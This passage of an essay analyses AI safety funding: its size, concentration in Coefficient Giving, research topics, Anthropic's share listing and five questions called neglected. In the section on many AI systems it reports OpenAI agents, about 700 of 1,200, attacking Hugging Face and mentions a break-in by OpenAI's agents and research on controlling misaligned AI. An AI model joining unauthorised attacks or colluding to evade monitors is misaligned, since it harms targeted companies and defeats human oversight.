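If these figures are right, spending will have more than tripled in a year. But two of the 2026 estimates are weak. Longview's website showed a total of $89 million at the end of 2025 and $266 million in June, and the compiler doubled the increase to cover the whole year. The OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, had announced $130 million in grants and planned to give $1 billion across all its causes, which include life sciences. The compiler guessed that a quarter of the billion would go to AI safety. Some money may also be counted twice, because a few of these funders give to one another.

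Only part of the total pays for technical research. Open Philanthropy's technical grants came to $40 million in 2024 and were on track to exceed $130 million in 2025, according to Mox's *Technical AI Safety Grantmaking Q+A with Open Philanthropy's Max Nadeau*, a notice for a recruitment event. The 2025 figure is about a third of what the funder gave to AI safety that year. It funded work on policy and on training new people separately.

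The table leaves out government funding. Business Today reported that the Alignment Project, run by the UK's AI Security Institute, had over £27 million ($34 million) for independent research after OpenAI added $7.5 million. That is about as much as the Survival and Flourishing Fund gives in a year. Grants range from £50,000 to £1 million and cover fields such as economics, cryptography and cognitive science, so the project may reach researchers who would not think to apply to an effective altruist fund. The table also leaves out what AI companies spend on the safety of their own systems, which could well exceed all the funding it lists.

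### How concentrated the money is

Coefficient Giving accounts for about 73% of the 2025 total and 56% of the expected 2026 total. Nearly all of this money comes from one couple, since Coefficient Giving expected to direct around $1 billion from Good Ventures alone in 2026, according to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*. If Longview and the OpenAI Foundation give only half of what the compiler projects, Coefficient Giving's 2026 share will rise to about two-thirds.

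Economists sometimes measure concentration as the number of equal-sized funders that would give the same level of concentration, which is one divided by the sum of the squared funding shares. By this measure, AI safety had the equivalent of fewer than two equal-sized funders in 2025 and has between two and three in 2026, so critics are accurate when they say the money comes from "a few donors".

Researchers have more alternatives than they used to when Coefficient Giving declines to fund a question. The other funders together gave about $150 million in 2025 and expect to give almost $800 million in 2026. Their priorities differ. Macroscopic Ventures, a Swiss non-profit, concentrates on misuse, the welfare of AI systems and cooperation between advanced systems. Jaan Tallinn's priorities for the Survival and Flourishing Fund include ways of restricting AI, such as liability laws and off-switches.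 The OpenAI Foundation lists the effects of AI on young people among its priorities. These differences count against the idea that a single set of beliefs decides what gets funded, though some of the newer funds are less independent than they look. Lightcone Commons, which started in 2026, got its first money from Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, among others.

Concentrated funding can be harmful even if the largest funder has excellent judgement. The forum post *Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big* argues that smart people working independently in different organisations hedge better than the same people in one office, and that a single dominant funder is a single point of failure. If one funder supplies three-quarters of the money and underestimates a question, that question loses most of its potential support, whereas two equal funders would both have to make the mistake for that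 to happen. This argument does not depend on anyone's values, so a donor who fully agrees with Coefficient Giving about extinction could accept it.

### What the largest funder paid for

Public records rarely break AI safety spending down by topic. *Brief analysis of OP technical AI safety funding* sorts Open Philanthropy's technical grants by research area. The analysis took a few hours and relied mostly on grant titles. At that point, Open Philanthropy had made $28 million of these grants in 2024, and 68% of the money went to evaluations and benchmarks, which test what AI systems can do. Technical funding for everything else fell from $62 million in 2022 to $43 million in 2023 and a projected $11 million in 2024.

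The analyst admits errors in the sorting, but a rough check supports the main result. Open Philanthropy's *Our progress in 2024 and plans for 2025* reports spending of roughly $25 million on benchmarks for AI agents, about 62% of the $40 million in the recruitment notice. The two totals differ, probably because the analysis came out before the year ended.

In 2024, the funder spent twice as much on measuring AI systems as on all other technical research combined. Most of the evaluation grants came from a single call for proposals on benchmarks. Peter Favaloro, who worked on the funder's technical grants, explained that a shortage of grantmakers had limited this spending, and that the team had found surprisingly few excellent projects ready to fund. The 2024 figures therefore mainly reflect what a small team had time to solicit, rather than a judgment about how much each kind of research was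 worth.

Neither side of the dispute can easily explain a fall of more than 80% in two years. It is far too large to reflect a considered judgment that everything except evaluations had become less important, so the criteria do not explain it. Disbelief in the risks does not explain it either, because the funder believed in them throughout. The analyst shared the funder's worry but disagreed about tractability, complaining that evaluations would show how dangerous systems emerge without preventing anyone from building them.

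The following year, Open Philanthropy published something close to a ranking of topics. *TAIS RFP research areas* (2025) describes 21 areas of technical research it was willing to fund, with a star beside its favourites and a dagger beside those that would face a high bar. It encouraged applicants with a choice to avoid the dagger topics. This makes later grant records harder to interpret, since a dagger topic may have few grants partly because researchers followed that advice.

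A 2024 forum post, *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities in AI safety right now*, shows that gaps in the records can have different causes. Many think tanks outside the United States did not want to appear influenced by an American organisation. Foundations cannot contribute to political campaigns. Technical non-profits probably got too little because the funder had trouble hiring. Only some gaps reflected a judgement about the work itself. For example, the funder thought that most research on agent foundations, the mathematical theory of how an ideal agent would reason, fell below its bar. At least two of these four gaps are therefore not evidence of the donors' beliefs.

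### Safety papers and ethics papers

Publication records also include work that universities, companies and governments pay for. The largest count is in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025). Roytburg and Miller separate AI safety, which they associate with deceptive systems, very capable AI and existential risk, from AI ethics, which deals with present harms such as biased decisions. They started with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, kept those that contained at least one of 216 keywords, and had a language model decide which of these were relevant. Of the 6,442 papers left, 2,874 matched only safety keywords, 2,959 matched only ethics keywords and 609 matched both.

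By this count, neither field is neglected compared with the other. That is a problem for critics who think safety money has crowded out work on present harms, and for funders who think everyone else already studies those harms while hardly anyone studies the larger risks. But the result depends on which publications Roytburg and Miller counted. Two of their three specialist conferences are about ethics and society. They also excluded preprints (papers posted online without peer review) to avoid counting the same work twice. Much AI safety research appears only as preprints, on company websites or on forums, so their count probably misses more safety work than ethics work.

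The study's main finding is that 83.1% of collaborations among the 4,564 authors with at least two papers in the sample were between people on the same side. If authors had chosen collaborators at random, the figure would have been about half. Only 5% of the papers account for more than 85% of the connections between the two sides, and removing the 400 best-connected authors raises the same-side share to 90.7%.

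The 83.1% may exclude authors whose papers covered both safety and ethics, who made up just over half of those 4,564. Roytburg and Miller also give separate in-group figures of 73.5% for safety and 68.2% for ethics, and all three percentages are exactly consistent if the calculation contains only two groups. They therefore seem to have excluded the mixed authors or assigned each of them to one group. If they excluded them, the 83.1% describes the more specialised half of the field and exaggerates how divided the whole field is.

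Money did not necessarily cause the division between the two groups of authors. Computer scientists and social theorists use different methods and work in different departments, so they might have stayed apart without any donor's involvement. But the division could still distort a funder's estimates of neglectedness, because someone who knows only the safety researchers will miss what the ethics researchers have already done on a topic. Few people are also ready to work on questions that need both kinds of expertise, which may be why fewer than one paper in ten combined the two.

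### What companies publish

An older study, *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024), collected 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. It put each paper in the category that fitted it best.

| Topic | Papers |
|---|---|
| Better ways of using human feedback in training | 31 |
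| Interpretability | 19 |
| Robustness to unusual inputs | 10 |
| Safety evaluations | 9 |
| Power-seeking | 3 |
| Honesty | 3 |
| Systems that are safe by design | 2 |
| Removing dangerous abilities | 2 |
| Deliberately built examples of misaligned AI | 1 |
| Interactions between AI systems | 0 |
| Controlling AI systems that may be misaligned | 0 |

Nearly two-thirds of the papers fall into the first two categories. The first has an obvious commercial use. Training on human feedback began as a safety technique, but it also makes chatbots more helpful, so a company would have reason to work on it even if it were unconcerned about catastrophe. Delaney and colleagues therefore looked at companies' incentives as well as their papers. They identified three topics that had few or no papers and where they did not expect incentives to improve much: deliberately built examples of misaligned AI,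 systems that are safe by design, and interactions between AI systems. They thought these might progress slowly without outside funding.

This is a sounder way to estimate neglectedness than counting papers, because it takes into account who will pay for the work later. It also avoids some errors in the count. Companies leave some safety research unpublished, either because competitors could use it or because writing a paper is inconvenient. The count also depends on how papers are classified. The table shows zero for DeepMind's work on interactions between AI systems because none of its papers on the topic was specifically about safety. An earlier version of the study left out some relevant papers because of a bug in the code. With only 80 papers in total, a few more could turn an empty topic into a moderately busy one.

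Even an accurate count of zero would not show that a topic deserved funding. The work might be too hard to start, or researchers might have tried it and given up. Delaney and colleagues warn against using their study alone to pick funding opportunities, since they did not assess how promising each approach was.

The last topic in the table, controlling AI systems that may be working against their developers, is a mildly encouraging case for funders. Redwood Research, a non-profit supported by Coefficient Giving, pioneered methods for this, and the UK's AI Security Institute now works on it too, according to Coefficient Giving. The three companies had published nothing specifically on the topic in the period studied. A philanthropist who followed the criteria would look for this kind of gap. But this is only one case, and the topic is close to Coefficient Giving's central concerns. A better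 test would be a topic that companies ignored and that mattered less in the funder's own worldview.

### Anthropic's listing

Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026 at $83 each, which valued the company at about $1.5 trillion. The company, its founders and its staff had promised to give away some of their shares. In *'Voluntary, revocable'*, Canelakes (2026) reports what the pledges were worth a few days later, at $87.64 a share. The table gives her figure for the fund and adjusts the others to the same price.

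| Source | Approximate value | When the money can move |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | $74bn | No timetable yet |
| Shares pledged by staff | $21bn | Mostly not before spring 2027 |
| Company match for those shares | $49bn | No separate date reported |
| Founders' pledge of 80% of their shares | $118bn | Up to a year after the listing |

The founders' pledge is the largest and least certain. Anthropic's filing describes it as a "voluntary, revocable" expression of intent, and the founders have not settled who will get the money. Staff can also put their shares in donor-advised funds, accounts that hold money until the donor recommends a charity. These funds don't have to make a minimum amount of grants each year, so the money could stay there for years.

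Nobody has announced how much will go to AI safety. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) suggests that the company's fund might make large donations to traditional non-profits or pay money directly to particular groups of people. The only problem it discusses at length is AI's effect on jobs, which Anthropic has already committed $200 million to studying and addressing. In 2016 Karnofsky ranked this kind of risk lower, partly because he thought it was somewhat less neglected. A large donor with different priorities can change how neglected a topic is even if nobody in AI safety revises its score.

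The staff's money seems more likely to reach AI safety. If a tenth of their pledges and the company's match went to the field over ten years, that would be about $700 million a year at the price above, adding roughly 40% to what the funders in the first table expect to give in 2026. The one-tenth share is invented, and the total depends on the share price, which varied by more than $30 in its first three trading sessions.

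More donors will not necessarily bring a wider range of opinions. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* warns of "group think", because many staff at Anthropic and at the non-profits they might support share a worldview. Transformer gets most of its funding from Coefficient Giving, so it has no obvious reason to exaggerate this problem. If the new donors follow Coefficient Giving's advice, the table of funders will look more diverse, but the same judgements will decide where the money goes.

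Financial interest could also leave some questions unfunded. People who own Anthropic shares would lose money if governments slowed AI development, and according to Transformer, groups that campaign for a pause are unlikely to receive much funding. Donors may have good reasons to reject those groups, but outsiders will find it hard to tell those reasons from self-interest. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, refuses money from AI companies and their executives, partly to avoid this suspicion.

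Stan (2026) points out in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that outside scrutiny of AI now depends on the valuations of the companies under scrutiny. Redwood Research, which OpenAI brought in to investigate a break-in by its own agents, runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving. If valuations fell, money for such work could fall too. For a funder who follows the criteria, one advantage of this dependence is that money would be most plentiful when AI was advancing fastest and the work was probably most urgent. But the work would still be needed after a crash in share prices, because the crash would not make existing AI systems safer.

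### What more money does to the claim of neglect

Annual AI safety funding has grown roughly 200-fold, from $9 million in 2017 to almost $1.8 billion. If returns are logarithmic, an additional dollar now does about one two-hundredth as much good as it did in 2017, unless AI safety has become more important or tractable. The field's neglectedness score on the 80,000 Hours scale has fallen by 4.6 points, including about one point between 2025 and 2026.

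Rising importance can offset only part of the drop in neglectedness. A donor who put the chance of catastrophe at 10% in 2017 can raise that estimate at most tenfold. Unless the donor now thinks a catastrophe would be worse, tractability would have to rise at least twentyfold to make up the rest. The new spending could still be worthwhile, because an extra dollar for AI safety in 2017 may have been worth hundreds of times more than the alternatives. But the argument that AI safety is neglected is far weaker in 2026 than it was when the field was tiny.

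The field may still be neglected when measured in people rather than dollars. A commenter on *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* extrapolated earlier counts to about 1,400 full-time AI safety workers in 2026. Dividing the expected funding by that number gives almost $1.3 million per person, even though many of them work for companies or governments and don't need grants. A grantmaker replied that 1,400 was probably too low, and some grants cover several years, so the true amount per person is probably smaller.

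Growth also makes questions that get none of the new money more neglected relative to others, even as the field as a whole becomes less neglected. Suppose a question received 3% of the money in 2025 and the same number of dollars in 2026, when that was less than 1% of the total. If 3% was the right share, and the question is as important and tractable relative to the others as before, the next dollar spent on it now does more than three times as much good as one spent on a typical question.

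A larger budget can also justify funding a question that was not worth funding before. Suppose again that question A has ten times the weight of question B, and that existing knowledge gives each a head start worth $15 million. A funder with $100 million should give B nothing, but the same funder with $1 billion should give it about $79 million. Refusing to fund a question may have been correct when Coefficient Giving spent $168 million a year and be wrong now that it spends a billion, even if nobody's view of the question has changed.

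A funder could reply that it is spending more because AI risk has become more pressing, and that it has not lowered its standard for grants. That would justify giving B nothing only if the new reasons for urgency applied mainly to A. Faster AI progress might apply mainly to A if A concerned the loss of control over AI systems and B concerned a slower harm. But faster progress also leaves less time to study the slower harm before it arrives. A funder who relies on this reply should explain why faster progress makes A more urgent than it makes B.

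### Small beside the spending on AI itself

Many people in AI safety would say that the imbalance between spending on capabilities and spending on safety matters more than how the safety money is divided. Anthropic alone raised $81.3 billion from its listing, and will presumably spend much of it on building and running more capable systems. The sum is about 45 times what the funders in the first table expect to give in 2026, and over 16 times the 80,000 Hours estimate for all AI safety philanthropy up to the middle of that year. Research shows a similar imbalance. Of the papers that Roytburg and Miller started with, 2.8% were purely about safety, or 6.3% if ethics and mixed papers are included.

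The imbalance between spending on AI capabilities and on safety is real, but it does not measure neglectedness, because most capabilities spending does not go towards addressing AI risk. That spending may raise importance by making dangerous systems arrive sooner. It may lower tractability if safety methods become obsolete before anyone can use them, or raise it by giving researchers better tools. Some of it also pays for safety work, as the history of training on human feedback shows, so the two budgets overlap.

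If the risk is large, the comparison is still a good reason for society to spend more on AI safety, because $1.8 billion is little to spend on reducing a serious chance of catastrophe. But even if total spending is far too low, the largest funder could have given one question too much and another too little. It would then make sense to raise the total and put more of the increase into the underfunded question.

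## Five questions said to be neglected, tested against the criteria

Few people know how much money or staff any particular question about AI receives. In *Cause prio cruxes in 2026?* (2025), Clatterbuck, Moss and colleagues asked effective altruists what they would most want to know before giving away $20 million. Kevin Xia replied that he often used neglectedness to compare parts of a cause but had no solid numbers for it.

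Without such numbers, it is hard to tell whether neglect is justified. But one can still ask who calls a question neglected, who funds work on it, and why funders don't give more. They may think the question is unimportant or intractable, or that others already fund it enough. The framework covers these reasons, but not others such as the law or a donor's patience.

### Discrimination and surveillance

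In October 2025, ten American foundations launched the Humanity AI coalition and promised $500 million over five years. They wanted to weaken wealthy developers' hold over AI, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Foundations Commit $500 Million to Curb AI Developers' Influence* (2025). John Palfrey, who runs one of the ten, the MacArthur Foundation, said the stakes were too high to leave decisions to "a handful of companies and leaders within them".

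AI safety funders have said little about why they leave harms such as biased decisions and surveillance alone. Coefficient Giving's call for new organisations, for example, was simply limited to catastrophic risks. The obvious defence is that other funders cover these harms, and Humanity AI is good evidence for it. As early as 2017, LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman gave $10 million to help start a fund for research on bias and accountability in AI, according to Observer's survey of technology donors.

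Under the budget rule, a funder can give nothing to a question if others already spend its full share. Humanity AI's pledge comes to $100 million a year, about one-eighteenth of the $1.79 billion that AI safety funders expect to give in 2026. AI safety funders can leave present harms to the foundations if those harms have less than one-eighteenth of the weight of catastrophic risks. In 2025, when AI safety received about $550 million, the same $100 million would have been enough for a question with almost a fifth of that weight. The defence therefore gets weaker as AI safety budgets grow, unless the foundations' budgets grow too.

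The $100 million also overstates what goes to discrimination and surveillance. The MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI* lists the arts, labour, democracy, education and security as the coalition's fields. In May 2026 the coalition announced a first round of grants totalling just over $18 million, according to Granted AI's *Ten Foundations, $500 Million, One Pooled Fund*. The AI Now Institute and the DAIR Institute, which study AI's effects on society, received $500,000 each. Granted AI counts twelve such grants, but Causeartist's *Humanity AI Awards $18M to Shape AI for the Public Good* (2026) counts nine.

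If a fifth of the pledge, or $20 million a year, goes to work on discrimination and surveillance, the defence works only for a funder who gives these harms less than about a ninetieth of the weight of catastrophe. For a donor who counts only people alive today and puts the chance of extinction at 1%, the expected loss is about 80 million lives, and a ninetieth of that is about 900,000. If research on both problems is equally tractable, the defence works for this donor only if discrimination and surveillance by AI will do less harm than 900,000 deaths. At a 0.1% chance of extinction, the threshold is 90,000 deaths. A donor who also counts future generations will find the defence easy to accept, but one who doesn't could reasonably accept or reject it.

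A total for public funding might settle the matter, but there is none to compare with the foundations' pledge. Roytburg and Miller found about as many papers on AI ethics as on AI safety, which suggests that universities and governments pay for a good deal of the ethics research. A count of papers doesn't show how much they spend on studying discrimination or surveillance.

Critics have a better case where a question needs both kinds of expertise. A civil rights group with a $500,000 grant probably can't work out how to remove a bias from inside a large model. A safety laboratory might be able to, but its usual funders haven't asked it to try.

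### Jobs and inequality

In 2016, Karnofsky gave jobs and inequality lower priority because he expected the harm to be gradual and less extreme than a catastrophe, and he considered the issue somewhat less neglected.

The claim about gradual harm has weakened most. It relied on society having time to respond, and Coefficient Giving now expects transformative AI sooner than it once did. Research on how to respond is also slow. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, pledged $10 million in 2015 to start the laboratory that became OpenResearch. Its $60 million trial followed 3,000 people on lower incomes in Texas and Illinois for three years. About a third received $1,000 a month and the rest received $50. According to Observer, the first results came in 2024, nine years after the pledge. If AI could displace large numbers of workers within a few years, a government that waited for the harm before commissioning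 a similar trial would get the results too late.

AI's effect on jobs is less neglected than it was in 2016, which makes a low ranking easier to defend. Anthropic has committed $200 million to studying and addressing it, and labour is one of Humanity AI's fields. But counting all $60 million of OpenResearch's cash study as research on automation would make the subject seem less neglected than it is. The study tested one possible remedy on people with low incomes, not on people who had lost their jobs to AI. Recipients spent much of the money on essentials and had more freedom to make decisions about work and housing, but cash alone didn't solve problems such as chronic illness. Altman has since become less convinced by a fixed basic income.

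Much of the money also comes from people who build AI, which could affect which remedies get studied, even though it doesn't change the dollar total. An AI company has more reason to fund research on worker retraining than on a heavy tax on AI companies.

The remaining reason, that losing jobs is less extreme than extinction, still depends on values. Michael Dickens, an independent researcher, defends it in a 2025 survey of gaps in AI safety that the research group Rethink Priorities commissioned. Dickens calls widespread unemployment bad but thinks extinction should come first because resources are limited. He adds that, to his knowledge, people who want to focus on lesser AI risks have never produced a cost-effectiveness estimate to support doing so. That challenge is fair, but it also applies to grantmakers who work on catastrophic risk, who mostly don't produce such estimates either.

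Dickens has a stronger argument. Someone who doubts that extinction is likely, or cares little about future generations, should probably give to farm animal welfare or something similar instead of any AI cause. Rejecting the funders' prior is therefore not enough to justify funding research on jobs, which also has to beat the best alternative outside AI.

Coefficient Giving seems to have found a way to make that comparison. Its $10–30 million call on AI in poorer countries, which includes job disruption, is titled *Global Health and Wellbeing in an Era of Transformative AI*. According to Arizona State University, the call funds research, policy and field-building, but not new AI tools for health. Judging by the title, work on jobs is competing for this money with work on malaria and lead exposure, not with work on extinction. If so, a question that was passed over in one budget has received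 some money from another, and nobody had to change their estimate of its importance.

### Political advocacy

Green-Lowe's claim that AI governance has three researchers for every advocate comes from a headcount he made in 2025. He checked the websites of relevant American organisations and their employees' LinkedIn pages, and sorted people mostly by job title. He counted the equivalent of 202.5 full-time researchers and 55.75 full-time advocates, a ratio of 3.6 to 1. He left out technical researchers, government employees and most professors because he was interested in people paid to influence AI policy.

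Researchers still outnumber advocates after some obvious corrections. Green-Lowe excluded the ten staff of his own organisation because he expected them to lose their jobs. Counting them all as advocates would lower the ratio to 3.1. He also left out Epoch AI, a research group with 22 staff, and adding them all as researchers would raise it to 4. If every researcher spent a tenth of their time on advocacy and was half as effective as a professional advocate, the ratio would be about 2.8. Green-Lowe didn't publish his list of names, out of respect for organisations that prefer a low profile, so outsiders would have to repeat the count to check it.

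Other people have since repeated the figure, but that doesn't make it better supported. Dickens cites Green-Lowe and says he did not seriously try to estimate how much work goes into each activity. Rethink Priorities' summary of his report puts funding for implementation, such as drafting bills and briefing officials, at less than 10% of funding for research, and attributes that number to "quick estimates". *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* gives the same figure of 3.6 and argues that research brings more status than advocacy does. It also reports that only one of 1,534 submissions to a United Nations dialogue on AI mentioned "takeover". This could mean that nobody has explained the risk to the groups that made the submissions, or that they heard about it and weren't persuaded.

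Whether 3.6 researchers for every advocate is too many depends on whether the field already knows which laws it wants. Green-Lowe argues that the ratio is wrong in itself, because researchers do good only by making advocates more effective. One surveyor is useful to a thousand builders, but if only two people are building a house, neither should spend all their time surveying. Dickens thinks the field has some idea of which laws it wants, and that more research would have diminishing returns. Someone who thinks the existing proposals are poor would want to improve them before hiring people to promote them.

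The best argument for the present balance between research and advocacy is that advocacy can do harm. *And the need for more AIS advocacy work*, which argues for more advocacy funding, concedes that bad research usually only wastes effort, whereas bad advocacy can turn AI into a partisan issue or lock in flawed rules. Suppose research and advocacy are equally valuable when they work, research never does harm, and failed advocacy does as much harm as successful advocacy does good. The budget rule then recommends spending 3.6 times as much on research as on advocacy if advocacy has a 64% chance of helping, and 1.25 times as much if the chance is 90%. Funders could defend their current spending with an estimate near 64%, but they haven't published one.

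Dickens is more optimistic. His review of research on protests found that peaceful ones increased public support, and he infers that tamer forms of advocacy are unlikely to backfire. He also cites a 2009 book on American lobbying, which found that most factors couldn't predict success, but that one of the best predictors was how many former government officials a side employed as lobbyists. This lends some support to Open Philanthropy's concern about the political skills of Green-Lowe's group, since who lobbies may matter more than how much they lobby.

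Much of the shortage comes from tax and charity law, not from the three criteria. Good Ventures is a private foundation, so it cannot legally pay for election campaigns, and the law severely limits its support for lobbying. The groups that lobby most freely in the United States are 501(c)(4) organisations, named after a section of the tax code, and donors can't deduct gifts to them. If a donor saves 37 cents in tax on each dollar given to an ordinary charity, a dollar for a lobbying group costs about 1.6 times as much. The framework can account for this by dividing the good done by the after-tax cost, and a factor of 1.6 would rarely reduce a grant to nothing. But because of the legal ban, money already inside a foundation can't go to an election campaign, however well the campaign scores on the criteria.

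Individuals and companies face fewer limits, and they spent heavily in 2026. Public First, a political group that favours stricter regulation of AI, raised $80 million by June, half of it from Anthropic (Arizona Capitol Times, 2026). It says it spent more than $63 million on the midterm elections (NDTV Profit, *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*). Leading the Future, a rival network that wants lighter regulation, spent at least $54 million. Its backers include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman.

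Official filings showed a lower figure. UA.News' *AI groups spent $15 million on US congressional elections*, which summarises a CNBC analysis, puts spending by groups that favour safeguards at about $39 million as of 20 October. Late spending and different counting methods may explain the difference.

Even the lower figure is large for this field. If an advocate costs $200,000 a year, $63 million would employ 315 advocates for a year, more than five times as many as Green-Lowe counted. But election money mostly buys advertising. It can help elect a sympathetic legislator without paying anyone to write the bill or explain it to her staff, the jobs that Dickens and Green-Lowe consider neglected.

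The results provide little evidence about tractability. Ten of Public First's 17 candidates won, compared with 41 of Leading the Future's 48, but NDTV Profit notes that many of Leading the Future's candidates had safe seats. The two networks backed opposing sides in a New York primary, where Public First spent about $15 million supporting Alex Bores, who wrote the state's AI safety law, and Leading the Future spent about $8 million against him. Bores lost by 39% to 35%. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, reported before the election that AI groups were changing tactics because of a backlash from both parties.

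Opponents also make neglectedness harder to measure. The formula counts only money spent on solving the problem, but in a contest the value of an extra dollar also depends on what the other side spends. If each side's chance of winning equals its share of total spending, an extra dollar does nothing when there is no opponent and does the most good when the opponent spends the same amount. Leading the Future's $54 million may therefore have made advocacy more valuable in 2026, even as Public First's millions made it less neglected.

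### Many AI systems at once

Most AI safety research examines one system at a time. In July 2026, agents built by OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR found that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents took part. If estimates of importance should change in response to events, funders should now rate risks from large groups of AI systems as more important than they did in June.

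Some people had already called the topic neglected. Delaney and colleagues found no safety papers on it from companies, and Hendrycks gave cooperative AI the top mark for neglectedness in a 2022 list.

The clearest source of money before the attack was Macroscopic Ventures, which gave about $30 million to AI safety in 2025. According to Granted AI, Macroscopic's interests include cooperative AI and coordination between agents, and it plans to distribute up to $100 million. That sum also has to cover AI policy, information security and research on whether AI systems can be conscious, so perhaps a fifth or a tenth of it is for work on interacting systems, though no funder has published the share.

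At least one funder had changed its view before the attack. In the summer of 2026, *New round of digital minds funding opportunities at Longview* invited research on trade and other interactions between AI agents, because these seemed more important than a year earlier, now that agents were acting more autonomously. However, the call was about the interests that AI systems might have, and its author noted that safety researchers had already discussed interactions between agents to some extent.

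Spending since the attack is harder to interpret. Coefficient Giving's total has risen sharply, but it had other reasons to spend more, including shorter timelines. According to Observer, its largest technical grant ever, up to $160 million, went to Resolution, a new non-profit that will study how to align AI systems with human interests. Some of that research may well cover groups of agents. A typical grant also takes months to investigate, so much of the response to a July attack might not appear in records by November.

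Flat spending also wouldn't prove that funders ignored the attack, because those who worried most beforehand have the least reason to change their grants. Suppose a funder thought there was a 20% chance that large groups of agents readily join in attacks nobody authorised, and that an event like this one was five times as likely if they do than if they don't. After the attack, the funder should raise the 20% to about 56%. The importance of the topic would nearly triple, and so should its share of the budget if that share was small. A funder who started at 80% should rise only to about 95%, which would justify less than a fifth more money.

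Whether the topic was neglected also depends on how it is defined. The attacking agents came from one company, so a funder could say that it was already paying for research on controlling AI systems that work against their developers, and that this research covers 700 agents as well as one. A critic could answer that methods for watching a single agent may fail when hundreds of them help one another. Both arguments are plausible, and the topic had either tens of millions of dollars or almost nothing, depending on which is right.

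No major funder appears to have explained why it spends little on interacting systems. Without a stated reason or a budget for the topic, it isn't possible to say whether the neglect was justified, or even how great it was.

### Digital minds and animals

In 2024 Good Ventures announced that it would stop funding several areas, which together made up less than 5% of its annual grantmaking and less than 10% of any one programme. It didn't publish a list, but readers of the forum thread *An update from Good Ventures* worked out that the areas included wild animals, invertebrates such as farmed shrimp, and digital minds (AI systems that might have experiences or interests of their own). Open Philanthropy's staff had hoped to make research on the moral status of digital minds a new focus area.

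This is the best-documented case of a donor declining to fund a question, because the donor gave his reasons. Good Ventures had expanded too quickly, and its leaders wanted fewer strategies, ones "on which our leaders feel more bought in" and had time for. The official statement said the decision was "not reflective of the value of their work", and Good Ventures expected to pass up significant opportunities for impact. It also made clear that the decision was its own, not that of Open Philanthropy's staff.

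In the forum thread, Moskovitz wrote that he generally thought all these areas were valuable in expectation, but that the cuts fell where he saw "low conviction + highest pain potential". He said that energy, attention, stress and political influence were more limited than money. He couldn't separate himself from responsibility for what he funded, and he didn't trust Open Philanthropy's judgement enough to stop checking. He preferred to forgo some value, and said of one community that he no longer wanted to be responsible for it "even if it seems to have positive EV" (expected value).

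The framework can account for part of this, because the scarce resource doesn't have to be money. Suppose a $1 million grant in a small, odd field does three times as much good per dollar as a $20 million grant in an established one, and each takes 100 hours of the donor's attention. The large grant still does almost seven times as much good per hour, so a donor who is short of time but not money should choose it. A donor spread across dozens of small causes may do more good by dropping a few, and Good Ventures did say it was stretched too thin.

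Conviction is harder to fit into the criteria. Moskovitz's example was insect welfare, where he worried that money would do more good for chickens, cows or pigs. He had thought about it for a long time and remained unconvinced. That is an ordinary disagreement about importance, and a critic could argue with it. The possibility of "pain" is different because it includes a donor's own stress and reputation, which aren't part of any estimate of importance, tractability or neglectedness. He did say that some of the harm would fall on the wider movement, and the framework should count harm of that kind. But nobody published an estimate of it, and one commenter observed that most of the recent bad press had concerned areas that Good Ventures still funded.

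Oliver Habryka, whose organisation Lightcone could no longer get this money for its AI safety work, thought the policy was closer to a blacklist of methods and associations than to a shorter list of priorities. He argued that people study digital minds because of what they expect AI to become, so excluding the subject limits in advance which conclusions researchers may reach. Moskovitz replied that the policy had to be broad because he couldn't know every grantee. His best defence was that he wanted other donors to pay for this work and share its costs.

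In May 2025, Longview, Macroscopic Ventures and The Navigation Fund started a Digital Sentience Consortium (zdgroff, 2025, *Digital sentience funding opportunities*). The Navigation Fund later passed its part to the Astera Institute (Longview Philanthropy, *Research Fellowships on Digital Sentience*). The Navigation Fund had also agreed to support Rethink Priorities' research on insects through 2026, but Rethink Priorities had no secure funding for its other projects on invertebrates and wild animals (*Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures*). By October 2025, Good Ventures was willing to consider digital minds again.

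The new donors didn't fill the whole gap. After its first round, the consortium still had about $2.5 million of vetted projects it couldn't fund, according to Longview Philanthropy's *Digital Sentience Fund*. That was about half a percent of what AI safety funders gave in 2025. In Longview's opinion the proposals were good, so this gap came from a lack of money rather than the lack of good proposals that funders often blame for gaps in AI safety.

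Low tractability might still justify spending little. Dickens considers digital minds extremely important and more neglected than misalignment, but he left them out of his recommendations because he expects transformative AI soon. He reasons that if advanced AI can help people answer these questions, there is little benefit in starting now, and if it can't, there isn't time to answer them. He admits that the decision deserved more thought than he gave it. He treats the problem as one that researchers either solve or don't, but partial answers could be useful. For instance, Longview asks in its 2026 call how far language models can report accurately on their own internal states. An imperfect answer might still help a company decide how seriously to take a model's claims that it is suffering.

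The best-known figure for the neglect of AI's effects on animals is weakly supported. Dickens's report is usually cited for the claim that work on AI and animals gets under 5% of AI safety resources. That figure appears without a citation in the summary that Rethink Priorities prepared. In the body of the report, Dickens says only that such work gets "much less than 20%" as much funding as AI safety.

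The true share is probably far below 5%, which would have been $27 million in 2025. In 2026 The Navigation Fund, Coefficient Giving and the Stray Dog Institute contributed to a pooled fund for AI and animals. Its organisers thought they could spend about $500,000 well, according to *Request for Proposals for AI x Animals*. A few small organisations do similar work with other money, but they would need more than fifty times that amount to reach 5% of even the 2025 total.

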